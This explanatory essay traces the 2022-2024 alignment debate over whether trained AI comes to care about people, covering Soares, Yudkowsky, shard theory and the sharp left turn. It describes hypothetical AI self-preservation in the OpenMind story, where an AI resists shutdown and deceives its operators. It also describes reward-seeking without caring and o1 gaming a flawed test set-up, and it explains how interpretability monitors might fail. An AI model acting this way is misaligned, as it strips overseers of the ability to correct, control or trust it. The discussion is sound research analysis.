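# The 2022 to 2024 debate over whether niceness is unnatural for trained AI

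## What the dispute was about and how it unfolded

Between 2022 and 2024, a small group of AI safety researchers argued, mostly on the web forum LessWrong, about whether an AI would come to care about people if developers trained it on human text, set it to work among people, and rewarded it for pleasant behaviour. The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It matters most for future systems so capable that humans could no longer correct or stop them.

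The dispute takes its name from *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), a short post by Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The post opens with the view Soares meant to attack. On this view, superintelligences are created by some training process, and there may not be many ways for a young mind to grow up successfully among other agents with their own desires if it is rewarded for playing nicely and penalized for crossing them. Such a mind may commonly adopt kindness and respect for others' wishes as core goals, much as humans do. The resulting AI might not share human taste in art or humour, but it would leave people a good part of the stars to use as they liked.

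Soares also presented evidence for this view. No simple change to human psychology makes people much more successful at reproducing, and sociopathy has not taken over the population. People can detect cheaters, and also those who want a deal but do not care about them. Such people do less well, so caring about others in a way they can verify seems to be an advantage. Soares tentatively attributed the view to Divia Eden, to the alignment researcher John Wentworth and to the advocates of shard theory, a research programme on how learning produces values.

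He thought it was wrong. He argued that human kindness is contingent, meaning that it depends on particular circumstances of evolution and brain design that could easily have been different, and that an AI with a different design and history would probably end up with something else. The word "unnatural" in his title means only that kindness is contingent, not that it doesn't occur in nature.

### Three things called niceness

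Some of the exchange is hard to follow because "nice" can mean at least three things. One is kind behaviour, which anyone can observe. For example, an AI system that helps an elderly man with his pension behaves kindly if it is patient with him, finds the mistake in his statement and does not cheat him.

A kind motive is harder to see. The system has one if its decisions aim partly at the man getting what he wants, as an end in itself, so that it would protect his money even when nobody checks and no reward follows. In the dispute, niceness, or kindness, mainly means caring about what other agents want for its own sake, including agents too weak to reward or punish you.

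Now suppose the same system has become powerful enough to take whatever it likes. It has also examined its values and revised them where they conflict, which alignment researchers call reflection. Its kindness is lasting if the system still cares about the man's wishes.

Hardly anyone in the debate doubted that training can produce kind behaviour. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems would keep improving on measures of alignment, and said this would not reassure him. He did not think a language model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions was much evidence either way. He admitted that people who were sceptical of his position would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because he expected little new evidence to appear before then.

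Soares disputed the inference from kind behaviour to kind motives, and from kind motives to lasting ones. He argued that an AI might find other ways to produce the rewarded behaviour before it developed any caring, and that any caring it did develop might not survive reflection. The shard theorists contested his pessimism about motives because they thought that rewards do build values in a learner. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, agreed with Soares that training would probably not produce kind motives by default, but he thought engineers might be able to design them in. A more optimistic group expected ordinary training to produce kind motives along with the behaviour. Paul Christiano's argument was about lasting kindness in very small amounts, enough for a powerful AI to spare a tiny share of its resources for the people who already exist.

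### How training shapes a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent sets them. If a network estimates that a house will sell for $300,000 and it sells for $350,000, gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats this for other houses. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and they are difficult to work out from the finished network.

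Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses gradient descent to teach the model to predict text. Given the words "the nurse held his", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word, "hand", slightly more likely. After training on an enormous amount of mostly human writing, the model can predict the words and actions of kind people very well. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether this gives the model any tendency to be kind, or only knowledge about kindness.

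Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward signal, and the reward function is the rule that determines which outcomes are rewarded. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of OpenAI training its model o1 on difficult questions and reinforcing the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Brains also have reward functions, which is why researchers on several sides of the debate kept returning to neuroscience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The activation strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke.

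Generalisation is the extension of trained behaviour to situations that the training did not include, and it can fail without obvious signs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training a model on "aligned" documents with training it on "misaligned" ones. The choice of documents made a difference on tests close to the training material. The gap narrowed as the tests moved further from that material, and scores were about the same on more realistic chat and agent tasks.

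### The comparison with evolution

Inclusive genetic fitness is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry, so an aunt who keeps her nephews alive raises her fitness without having a child. Natural selection favours it, but people do not aim at it. They eat because food tastes good, and they invented condoms. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares thought this should be uncontroversial. He also claimed, though he considered this more open to argument, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness.

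The comparison relies on a picture of two nested processes. Evolution is the slow outer loop that shaped the human brain, and the brain's own, faster learning during a lifetime is the inner loop. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope, one of the founders of shard theory, set out the argument he wanted to rebut. In that argument, gradient descent plays the role of evolution and creates some "inner thing" inside the AI, which then gains abilities much faster than gradient descent could insert them, just as human civilisation developed very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

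Much of the dispute depended on whether gradient descent is more like natural selection or more like the learning that happens in a child's brain between birth and adulthood. Yudkowsky treated natural selection and gradient descent as two outer loops of the same general sort, in a 2022 passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. If he was right, the only precedent is discouraging, since evolution selected hard for a single thing and produced creatures who want other things. Pope thought gradient descent was more like a child's learning, in which case the precedent is billions of people, most of whom grew up to care at least somewhat about others. In Filan's podcast interview with him (2023), he said that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top" (reinforcement learning) to direct it.

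### Who took part

In mid-2022, Soares and Yudkowsky tried to explain why they expected alignment to fail. On 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) listed the reasons in *AGI ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Ten days later, Soares described the problem he considered most neglected.

Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, developed shard theory with Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University who was applying language-processing techniques to biological data. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that activates in certain situations, such as a tendency to help a crying friend. Pope told Filan that the best way to align an AI was to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in humans. He compared this to having a second painter copy a painting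 instead of photographing it. The photograph captures the colours more exactly, but the painter also reproduces the texture of the brushwork, which the photographer may not have thought to record. Pope thought human values were likewise full of features nobody had thought to record.

Byrnes was working on what he calls brain-like AGI, a future system that would learn the way he thinks the brain does, using a built-in reward function and a learned model of the world. Wentworth studied natural abstractions, concepts that many different learners would form because the world's structure favours them. If human values are among those concepts, an AI might pick them up without much help. The camps had ties to each other. David Udell, for example, wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) while working in a training programme under Wentworth, and he thanked Turner, Pope and Byrnes for their comments.

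Nora Belrose and Beren Millidge argued for something close to alignment by default, the view that ordinary training has a good chance of producing an AI that wants what its makers intended. Belrose led research on the inner workings of language models at the open-source group EleutherAI, and Millidge was a machine-learning researcher with a background in computational neuroscience. Christiano had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center. He thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but he found it hard to justify MIRI's near-certainty that an AI would not care about humans at all.

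### Timeline

LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* and *Shard Theory* index the site's dated posts on those subjects. LessWrong (2022) lists posts from October 2022, and LessWrong (2024) lists posts from late September 2024.

- 15 June 2022: Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, which introduced the "sharp left turn", his predicted moment when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.
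- 12 July 2022: Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, complained that most other research plans left this problem aside.
- 14 July 2022: Turner and Pope proposed, in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, that researchers study how people come by their values.
- 25 July 2022: Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with rewards need not produce an AI that wants reward.
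- 13 August 2022: Pope published *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*.
- 4 September 2022: Pope and Turner set out their theory in *The shard theory of human values*.
- 6 October 2022: Turner applied it to a standard test problem, how to train an AI that wants to make diamonds.
- 13 October 2022: Soares published *Niceness is unnatural*.
- 13 October 2022: Later the same day, Soares answered Turner's diamond proposal in *Contra shard theory*.
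- 18 October 2022: Soares rejected a different hope, that an AI without kindness would spare people as part of a bargain, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.
- 20 October 2022: The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory on the ground that human values are partly heritable.
- 11 April 2023: Pope published *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.
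- 2023: Christiano replied to another Soares post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and the two argued in the comments over whether an AI might be very slightly kind.
- 15 June 2023: Filan released his interview with Pope.
- 5 October 2023: The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope's April post.
- 12 October 2023: Jacob Cannell turned the evolutionary argument round in *Evolution Solved Alignment*.
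- Late 2023: Belrose and Pope made the optimists' case in *AI is easy to control*.
- 16 January 2024: The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the ethics of sharing a world with agents whose values differ, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024).
- 2024: Millidge reversed Soares's slogan in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*.
- 23 September 2024: Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences that do not care about people would not leave Earth even its tiny share of sunlight.
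- 24 September 2024: A LessWrong member posting as Raemon republished the exchange between Christiano and Soares, called the matter unresolved and asked others to take it up, since the original participants seemed tired of it.

The post that gave the dispute its name received only 20 comments, compared with 65 on Pope's April 2023 post and 141 on Yudkowsky's sunlight essay. Much of the argument about niceness took place on posts whose titles do not mention it.

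AI systems changed greatly during the debate. In June 2022, Soares described an imaginary AI company that trained its systems in video games and simulated worlds to follow objectives stated in English and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. He wrote his October 2022 posts some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, the shard theorists experimented on a small network that solved mazes and on GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

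By September 2024 Yudkowsky could point to what o1 did in a computer-security test. The software it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 exploited another fault in the test set-up to launch a new copy of the software and have it print the answer. In January 2025 Byrnes remarked that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and joked that he might have missed news of one in the past few hours. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures and were working as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

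Neither side's early picture fits these systems well. They first learn from human text, unlike Soares's game-players, and developers then give them far more reinforcement learning than the small amount Pope had in mind.

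## Soares's case that human niceness is contingent

According to Soares, supporters of the view he attacked admit that training might fail to make an AI kind. They think it would succeed often enough that developers who try for kindness can get a young AI into the right "basin", a region of possible minds from which further learning leads to roughly the same place. With more luck, they think, the AI would also share people's sense of humour.

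The best evidence for this view comes from sociopaths. Caring about others takes time and food, and is sometimes dangerous. Someone who only pretended to care would seem to get the benefits of friendship without making these sacrifices, and natural selection has had a very long time to spread that trait. Yet sociopaths are still a minority. If the most reliable way for a human to look caring is to care, the same might hold for an AI that works among people who watch it closely.

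*Niceness is unnatural* answers with four propositions. Soares does not come back to the sociopaths, but his first proposition suggests a reply.

### Other ways to do the same work

Soares argues that people are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children than their less kind siblings. Kindness presumably made it easier to form alliances, since others needed less proof before trusting a kind person. An agent can get that benefit by partly adopting its allies' values, but Soares lists other ways. It can build a reputation for honesty over years. It can be "cognitively legible", so that others can see how it thinks and check its intentions. Or it can merge completely with a potential ally as soon as they meet, so that there is no separate ally to betray.

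The limited success of sociopaths suggests that humans do better with caring than without it, but this is weaker evidence about AI. A sociopath has a human brain with much of the caring missing and nothing added to make up for it. Like other humans, he can build a reputation, but he is hard to read and cannot merge with anyone else. He has no direct way to show a business partner that he means to keep a promise, whereas two AI systems that could read each other's code would have one.

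The claim that caring is one of several routes to behaviour that earns trust is modest. A single working alternative would prove it, and would refute the idea that a mind must care about others to succeed among them, but it would not show that caring is unlikely. Suppose an AI system helps an elderly man with his pension, and its developers reward it for good customer ratings and for passing spot checks. It might do well because it wants the man to get his money, or because it has learned never to write anything false that a checker could catch. Which of these gradient descent reaches first depends on what the network already contains after pretraining, and a list of possible routes is not enough to determine that.

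Yudkowsky and Soares applied the same reasoning to other traits in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. On the page *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they compare kindness to curiosity and boredom, which help humans understand their environment. They argue that an AI could do this in another way, much as a submarine moves through water without really swimming.

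A commenter under Soares's post objected that the first proposition relies on the word "presumably". The commenter pointed out that nobody knows how people became better at forming alliances, and that components of niceness may have made them better at it. The commenter wanted experiments instead of more argument.

This objection has some merit, because Yudkowsky had given a different account in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay from his earlier collection, the Sequences. He guessed there that fellow-feeling began with a mother's love for her children, or with love between siblings, and later extended to allies. A reputation for honesty could not replace that love, since a baby needs feeding whether or not it trusts its mother. Still, the objection weakens Soares's history more than his prediction, which depends on whether an AI could earn its own rewards without caring, not on what happened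 to early humans.

### The details of human kindness

Soares's second proposition is that even if an AI adopts some of other people's aims, a great deal is still unsettled. This includes how many of their aims it adopts and how strongly, how long its patience lasts, how it protects itself from people who exploit it, which kinds of cheating it notices, and when its tolerance of a stranger turns into friendship. In humans, these details came partly from the ancestral environment, which shaped the genome, and partly from a brain made of slow neurons that work in parallel on a limited supply of calories. Soares thinks they would be different in a very different mind, which would end up with something humans would not recognise as niceness.

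Soares would expect this much detail even before looking for it. Evolution selected for fitness, and kindness correlated with fitness only under certain conditions. It would be surprising if such a goal could form in only one way, or if the result did not depend on the conditions.

Yudkowsky described those conditions in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023), an edited chat with the blogger Scott Alexander. He thought ancestral life was messier than the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a common model of cooperation in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Reputations were unreliable, some people tried to deceive others, others tried to catch the deceivers, and the contest settled at a point where neither side had quite won. He said the way to get humans again was to rerun something a lot like Earth, which he thought would be immoral.

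A different evolutionary history would have produced different instincts. Vampire bats feed one another blood, and in *Sympathetic Minds* Yudkowsky pointed out that a species could have a narrow urge like that instead of a general urge to please its friends. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the 2025 supplement, describes hypothetical aliens that became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Evolution might have given them instincts tied to exact degrees of kinship, so they would treat someone who shares 50 percent of their origins differently from someone who shares 12.5 percent. They might then form alliances only on the basis of shared genes or explicit understanding, and never develop warmth that could extend to just anyone.

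The strength of this argument depends on how sensitive the outcome is to the details. Soares gives an example of high sensitivity. Power corrupts humans, and a slightly different sort of power might corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, which nobody had guarded against because no human behaves like that. But humans differ widely in patience, trust and forgiveness, and most still care about others to some extent. One commenter asked Soares to argue for high sensitivity directly, since the importance of all the details depends on it, and his post does not really do so. The post does support another, more limited conclusion he draws, that kindness has many parts that could fail in unexpected ways if developers make it their main plan for safety. Christiano later asked for so little kindness that many of these details might not matter.

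### Empathy and shared machinery

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for predicting someone by putting your own brain into a similar state, and "sympathy" for sharing what they feel, so that their pain hurts you. The two usually go together in people. Soares uses "empathy" more loosely. His third proposition is that humans may have come to share each other's feelings because of a quirk in how they predict each other.

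Early humans needed to know who would help them and who would betray them. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but each person had one much like everyone else's, so they evolved the ability to predict what others would think by imagining being them. Imagining being someone else also affects your own feelings, which is why you wince when someone drops a rock on their foot. This turned out to be useful, because a person who feels what friends feel knows how to do them favours, and people return favours.

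In the Alexander and Yudkowsky chat, Yudkowsky explained why evolution would take this shortcut. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. He assumed that 90 percent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest specifies the brain's wiring, which leaves about 7.5 megabytes to describe 100 trillion connections. Even a pretty good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, and every new part has to build on old ones.

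The two percentages are rough guesses, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the genome would still be tiny compared with the brain. Evolution could build a very simple circuit on top of existing machinery. An abstract desire for one's relatives to get what they want would have been much harder to build, because the genome would also have needed to define "wanting".

Gradient descent adjusts a much larger network directly and does not have to compress its results into something as small as a genome. Soares adds that an AI might have nothing corresponding to human emotions, and that many separate parts of it might serve the function of pain in people. It would then be less likely to represent humans in the same format as itself, so imagining a person's pain would not trigger anything like pain in the AI.

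Yudkowsky's original reason for expecting this fits neural networks poorly. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he imagined an AI that decides how to use its own computing power. Such an AI would model a human separately and keep that human's feelings apart from its own. A neural network doesn't decide this during training, because gradient descent shapes whatever the network uses to predict people.

*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a reason that fits neural networks better. A network does not begin with a humanlike brain that it could reuse. It has no toes or pain nerves, so it has to learn about stubbed toes from the outside. That is true at the start of training, but by the end of pretraining a language model has learned to continue what people write when they are hurt, and it produces its own answers with the same parameters. Its model of people might overlap with any model it has of itself, for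 reasons unrelated to ancestry. Overlap might not be enough to make it care, and Byrnes thought human kindness also needs built-in social drives.

Soares offered his account of empathy as an example and wrote that he was not claiming "checkmate". If empathy turns out to come from somewhere else in the brain, he thinks his point holds, because empathy will still come from some specific mechanism that an AI may lack. He suggests that someone who knew only biology might expect all powerful machines to be squishy, and most of them to taste good after long enough over a fire, but nobody who understands how a car works expects it to taste good.

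Soares's argument relies on the premise that the same rewards can affect learners with different designs differently. This is hard to deny, but showing that a different learner would be unkind takes more argument. Soares thinks that where humans learn kindness, most designs that don't closely resemble the human one would learn something else. He may be right, but he could generalise from only one kind of mind with human-level ability.

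### How a child learns not to steal

Alexander asked about the same premise using the example of parents who punish a child for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught, but most acquire some real aversion to stealing, and at least a few of them would keep it even if they had absolute power. Alexander asked why an AI would not do the same.

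Yudkowsky replied with an analogy about fur. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather, but the cold does not contain the instructions for a coat, and an animal of another species left out in the same cold will not necessarily grow one. Growing a coat only in response to cold takes more built-in machinery than growing one regardless. He argued that a good upbringing similarly determines which of the options supplied by human genes develop. He had heard that children in fairly bad situations can still develop sympathy, and he thought this was because human brains make sympathy easy to develop. He also thought the Soviet Union had tested the opposite view by trying to raise a new kind of human, and that the attempt had failed.

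Alexander suggested an explanation that needs no such list. A five-year-old considers two rules, never stealing and stealing only when he won't get caught. Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the sneaky rule keeps failing and the child settles on never stealing. He then never experiments enough to discover that the sneaky rule would work now that he is older. If this is how it happens, an AI might pick up honest habits in the same way, but only if it is bad at judging when it will get caught while those habits are forming. An AI that can tell when its trainers are checking would learn that sneaking works.

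Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion for a different reason. He thought experimental psychology had already shown that people have built-in responses to stealing and cheating. He took results from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people must work out how to test a rule, as a sign that humans have built-in cheater detectors. People do badly with a rule such as "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red", but much better if the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be over 18.

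A commenter on the chat thought people might do better simply because the drinking rule is sensible and they can guess it without much logic. The same commenter believed that humans have strong innate motivations and accepted that cheater detection might be among them, so they disputed the evidence rather than the general picture. Another commenter doubted that the Soviet experiment was a serious one. Yudkowsky may well be right about the parts list, but he was more confident than these two examples justify.

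### What reflection might do

For his fourth proposition, Soares supposes that training has given the AI some real caring. He expects this caring to be patchy, since it would consist of whatever happened to correlate with reward during training. A capable AI that reflected on its goals might resolve the conflicts among them at the expense of kindness.

Soares gives two examples of how an AI might lose its niceness on reflection. In the first, an AI is kind when it reasons about particular people but recommends many unkind strategies when it reasons about game theory in the abstract. It decides on reflection that the theory is right, so it replaces its kindness with tools that work just as well but don't require it to value anyone's welfare for its own sake. In the second, an AI is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and it notices that this niceness doesn't extend to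 people it can't see. A human who found such a gap might start caring about distant people too, but the AI might instead resolve the inconsistency by no longer caring about the person in front of it.

Soares concedes that these stories are implausible as specific predictions. He argues more generally that small differences in how an agent revises its values can lead to large differences in what it does. He supports this with human examples. Someone enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection sides with the doubt, although the enjoyment was much stronger. Other people read a few philosophy books and commit themselves to religion or nihilism.

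The sneering example only partly supports Soares's argument, because reflection made that person kinder. It shows that the results of reflection are hard to predict from the strength of the feelings that go into it. Soares's stronger conclusion, that kindness would probably get "shredded", also depends on his second proposition. If only a few of the possible outcomes are kind, a process that could end almost anywhere will probably end somewhere unkind.

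Soares's argument also requires that the AI's kindness have little influence on how the AI changes. An AI that cared about people and approved of caring might refuse a proposed change if it saw that the change would make it stop caring, and defenders of shard theory replied along these lines. Soares's examples make more sense for an earlier stage, when kindness is one habit among many and the AI has not yet decided whether to keep it.

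### A prediction about training

Soares presents his last proposition as a fallback. He argues that even if an AI's kindness somehow came out close to the human sort, small differences in how the AI reflects could still lead it far from human kindness. This makes his case hard to answer with a single reply. But the four propositions are not independent chances of failure that can be multiplied together, because his points about details, empathy and reflection all assume that the AI's mind is very unlike a human one. If training on human text makes that mind less alien than he supposed, all three points get weaker.

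Soares's argument does not rule out a kind AI, since he writes about what is "likely" or "liable" to happen when developers reward an AI for nice behaviour. In the Alexander and Yudkowsky chat, Alexander asked whether an engineer could build a network with the same structure as a brain, give it the same training data and get the same morals. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no, because with current tools a child's experiences are not even in the right format for gradient descent. Some commenters thought the answer had to be yes, since the same structure with the same experiences would give the same result. These answers are compatible if Yudkowsky meant that nobody can build such a network with present methods and the commenters meant that such a network, if built, would have the same morals.

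*Human Values Are Contingent* says that getting an AI to want the right things robustly "doesn't seem theoretically impossible." Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries would find engineering tricks that help, but they don't think researchers will have either the time or the retries.

Yudkowsky often sounded more certain than this. He told Alexander that several things would go wrong at once, and that humanity would not be saved even if one or even three of them went exactly as they do in ordinary children. The case for contingency gives reasons to doubt that training will produce kindness, but it cannot support that much confidence by itself. Yudkowsky combined it with other arguments that an AI without kindness would be fatal and that nobody would get a second try.

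### Robot arms, culture and aliens

The 2025 supplement repeats the argument from empathy and adds a comparison with robot arms. Someone who knew only living arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin so that it could bend, and vessels to carry something like blood. Living arms have those features mostly because evolution could build them easily. A metal arm with an electric motor works well without them.

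The robot arm example shows that a job does not dictate the design of whatever does it, but it is a weaker guide to what training will produce. Engineers choose the parts of a robot arm, whereas gradient descent finds the contents of a neural network. A robot arm also only has to move things, while pretraining requires a model to reproduce human writing in great detail, so there is more reason to expect the model to resemble humans.

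*Human Values Are Contingent* also considers culture, which Soares had left out in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people's values depend on historical accidents as well as biological ones. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, with an important role in ending most slavery. That belief may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send missionaries abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think humanity would have reached the same ideal without it, but they don't believe history happened that way.

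One episode cannot show that there was no other route. The example could also help the other side, because if culture produced much of human niceness, a model trained on the written record of that culture has already received much of its influence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that culture's effects depended on the exact makeup of human brains. They argue that a different species would have reacted differently to each event and its later history would have diverged, so developers cannot just "raise the AI like a child".

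A commenter objected to Soares's title and suggested "Niceness is contingent" instead, because kind values occur often and reliably in nature and are therefore natural. The suggested title is more accurate and less confusing, since a trait can be very reliable within a species and still depend on circumstances that the whole species shares. For example, nearly all humans are born with ten fingers, but that is little evidence of how many an alien would have.

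Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure how often kindness would appear among aliens. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky allowed that a significant fraction of intelligent species might have sympathy, since what happened once could happen again. In the supplement, he and Soares write that they would be "only saddened, not shocked" if just 1 percent of the aliens they met cared about beings unlike themselves. They use that figure to show how rare kindness could be without surprising them, not as an estimate.

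Yudkowsky and Soares still think kindness is much more likely to arise in an alien society than in an AI that has only solved artificial problems and predicted human text, even though the aliens would never have read any human writing. So they must believe that evolving and living among others does far more to make a mind kind than learning to predict everything humans have written about kindness.

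## The sharp left turn: why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

Four months before he wrote about niceness, Soares published a broader argument for pessimism that applies to any aim developers might try to train into an AI, including kindness, honesty and willingness to accept shutdown. He claimed that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment is how well an AI's aims match what its developers intended. He expected an AI that became far more capable than it was in training to stay competent in new situations but to stop doing what its developers wanted. He called the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn".

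Soares was pessimistic about the problem because almost nobody seemed to be working on it, and because humanity would probably have to solve it before gaining much experience with general AI. He did not think it was unusually hard by the standards of science.

### The steps of the argument

Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. It would not need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. It would not need to redesign itself either, just as people far outstrip other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

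He thought such an AI was likely because very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. An AI trained to find faults in engines and one trained to run a warehouse will both do better if they notice when a guess has failed and plan several steps ahead. Soares compared these lessons to arithmetic, in which a few simple laws explain countless facts about pooling and sharing bags of apples. He described good thinking as an "attractor well", a state that learners reach from many starting points.

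Yudkowsky had made a similar point ten days earlier, in the passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Yudkowsky wrote that when a learner has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and gradient descent can then correct whatever produced the mistake.

Reality does not correct an AI's aims in this way. If one chemist wants to cure a disease and an equally skilled chemist wants to make a poison, the second chemist's bad purpose does not make his experiments fail. In Soares's terms, the AI's goal is a "free parameter" of the well, and no second well pulls that goal towards what people want.

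Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training only in the cases they test, and an AI that seeks good ratings may act just like a kind one in all of those cases.

Most of the argument depends on this step, which is also the easiest to dispute. A language model learns from text full of human aims, which might draw its own aims towards them, even though facts about chemistry do not. Some optimists later argued that alignment generalises further than capabilities. A commenter on Soares's side allowed that human values might have a basin of their own, but compared it to a teacup next to the Grand Canyon, and thought an AI would probably lose those values as its capabilities grew.

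Greater ability also gives an AI reasons to work around the restraints its developers trained into it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI is still running. A weak AI may never notice that its habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way of its goal, but a stronger one would. Soares expected the stronger AI to lose the habit, much as people stop making mistakes in sums once they learn arithmetic properly.

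The comparison with arithmetic holds only if the AI has other aims that shutdown would frustrate. A wrong sum is a mistake for anyone who wants the right total. But if an AI valued human control enough for its own sake, accepting shutdown would not be a mistake, and clearer thinking would not give it a reason to resist.

### What happens at OpenMind

Soares illustrated the argument with OpenMind, an imaginary company that trains AI systems in video games. The team trains an AI to follow objectives stated in English. They also teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, as practice for keeping its effects on the world small. The AI learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, just as well as other questions. The team decides that alignment was easy and that MIRI's warnings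 made little sense.

Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond the games. OpenMind had also trained it to stop convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely. That lesson carries over to the new situations, but the lesson about shutdown does not. The AI starts trying to stay switched on, and it is willing to deceive its operators if that helps.

The lessons about avoiding wishful thinking and accepting shutdown both worked in the games, and the team could not have predicted from any test result in that period which one would fail. But the AI has its own reasons to avoid wishful thinking, which would hinder it in almost anything it tried to do, while accepting shutdown mainly helps the operators. The story is only an illustration, since Soares chose the ending, but it makes his prediction more specific. He expected habits to last if they help the AI and to fail if they put it at a disadvantage.

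### Learning that happens outside training

In his July follow-up, Soares described the objection that training should improve an AI's abilities and its aims together. He attributed it to another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, but warned that he might be summarising Hebbar poorly. On this view, whenever the AI tries something, gradient descent adjusts it according to how well the result promotes what its developers value. If the developers could judge results perfectly, each adjustment would teach the AI a little about both how to get things done and what to get done. With enough training, it should end up both capable and aligned.

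Soares replied that this assumes all of the AI's gains come from training. Much of what modern humans can do depends on their culture and textbooks, and very little of that is in their genomes. He expected an AI to make many of its gains in a similar way, by building on what it had already worked out, and he did not expect its alignment to improve along with them.

Byrnes explained more clearly how this could happen. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. They produce ideas, keep the consistent ones, and build on them. As Byrnes understood Soares and Yudkowsky, this process works in any field because experiments and consistency checks can show whether an idea is true, though they cannot show whether an outcome is good.

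The process also keeps changing the learner's circumstances. Suppose developers train an AI never to lie to customers. After a year of working on its own, it might have found ways to influence people that don't involve lying and that nobody thought of during training. Its training against lying would barely cover them.

Some researchers hoped to deal with this by training a second system to report information held by the first, so that developers could catch plans for deception early and train them away. Soares asked readers to imagine scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. For millions of years, researchers could use the scans to understand vision. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and researchers can no longer use the same tools to interpret its thoughts. He thought that tools for reading an AI's mind would probably fail in the same way, at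 the point when developers needed them most.

Hebbar's objection still has force for an AI that improves mainly through training, because its developers have a chance to correct its aims as often as they improve its skills. It has less force for an AI that learns a great deal while it works, because developers lose that chance when learning happens outside training. But such learning does not by itself make the AI's aims worse. The aims must already be flawed, or become flawed later for some other reason.

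### What the human example supports

Soares supported his prediction by comparing training to evolution. Apes could not have eaten or had sex for the sake of genetic fitness, because they could not think about it. Humans can think about it but still did not make it their goal. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

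He also thought the human example showed that abilities can rise sharply. With their machines, humans easily beat other animals at flying fast, flying high and carrying cargo. Critics later disputed how far any of this applies to AI.

Even if the comparison holds, it suggests that an AI would keep its actual aims in new circumstances, where those aims might no longer lead to what its makers wanted. It is much weaker evidence that an AI that really cared about people would stop caring. Humans did not lose their love of good food when they became cleverer, and fitness had never been one of their aims. Soares himself observed that clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs but are not tempted to rewire their brains so that they eat only in order to reproduce.

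### How the two arguments fit together

The niceness argument is that training is unlikely to make an AI care about people. The sharp left turn argument is that any good behaviour that training does produce may not last once the AI becomes much more capable. Either claim could be true without the other.

Suppose Soares is right about niceness but no sharp left turn ever comes. An AI that manages pensions would never care about its clients, but it would treat them well because its developers kept correcting it. It might still become dangerous, but its abilities would grow slowly, in step with its training. The developers would therefore have years to find out what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, notice that it is callous, and try something else.

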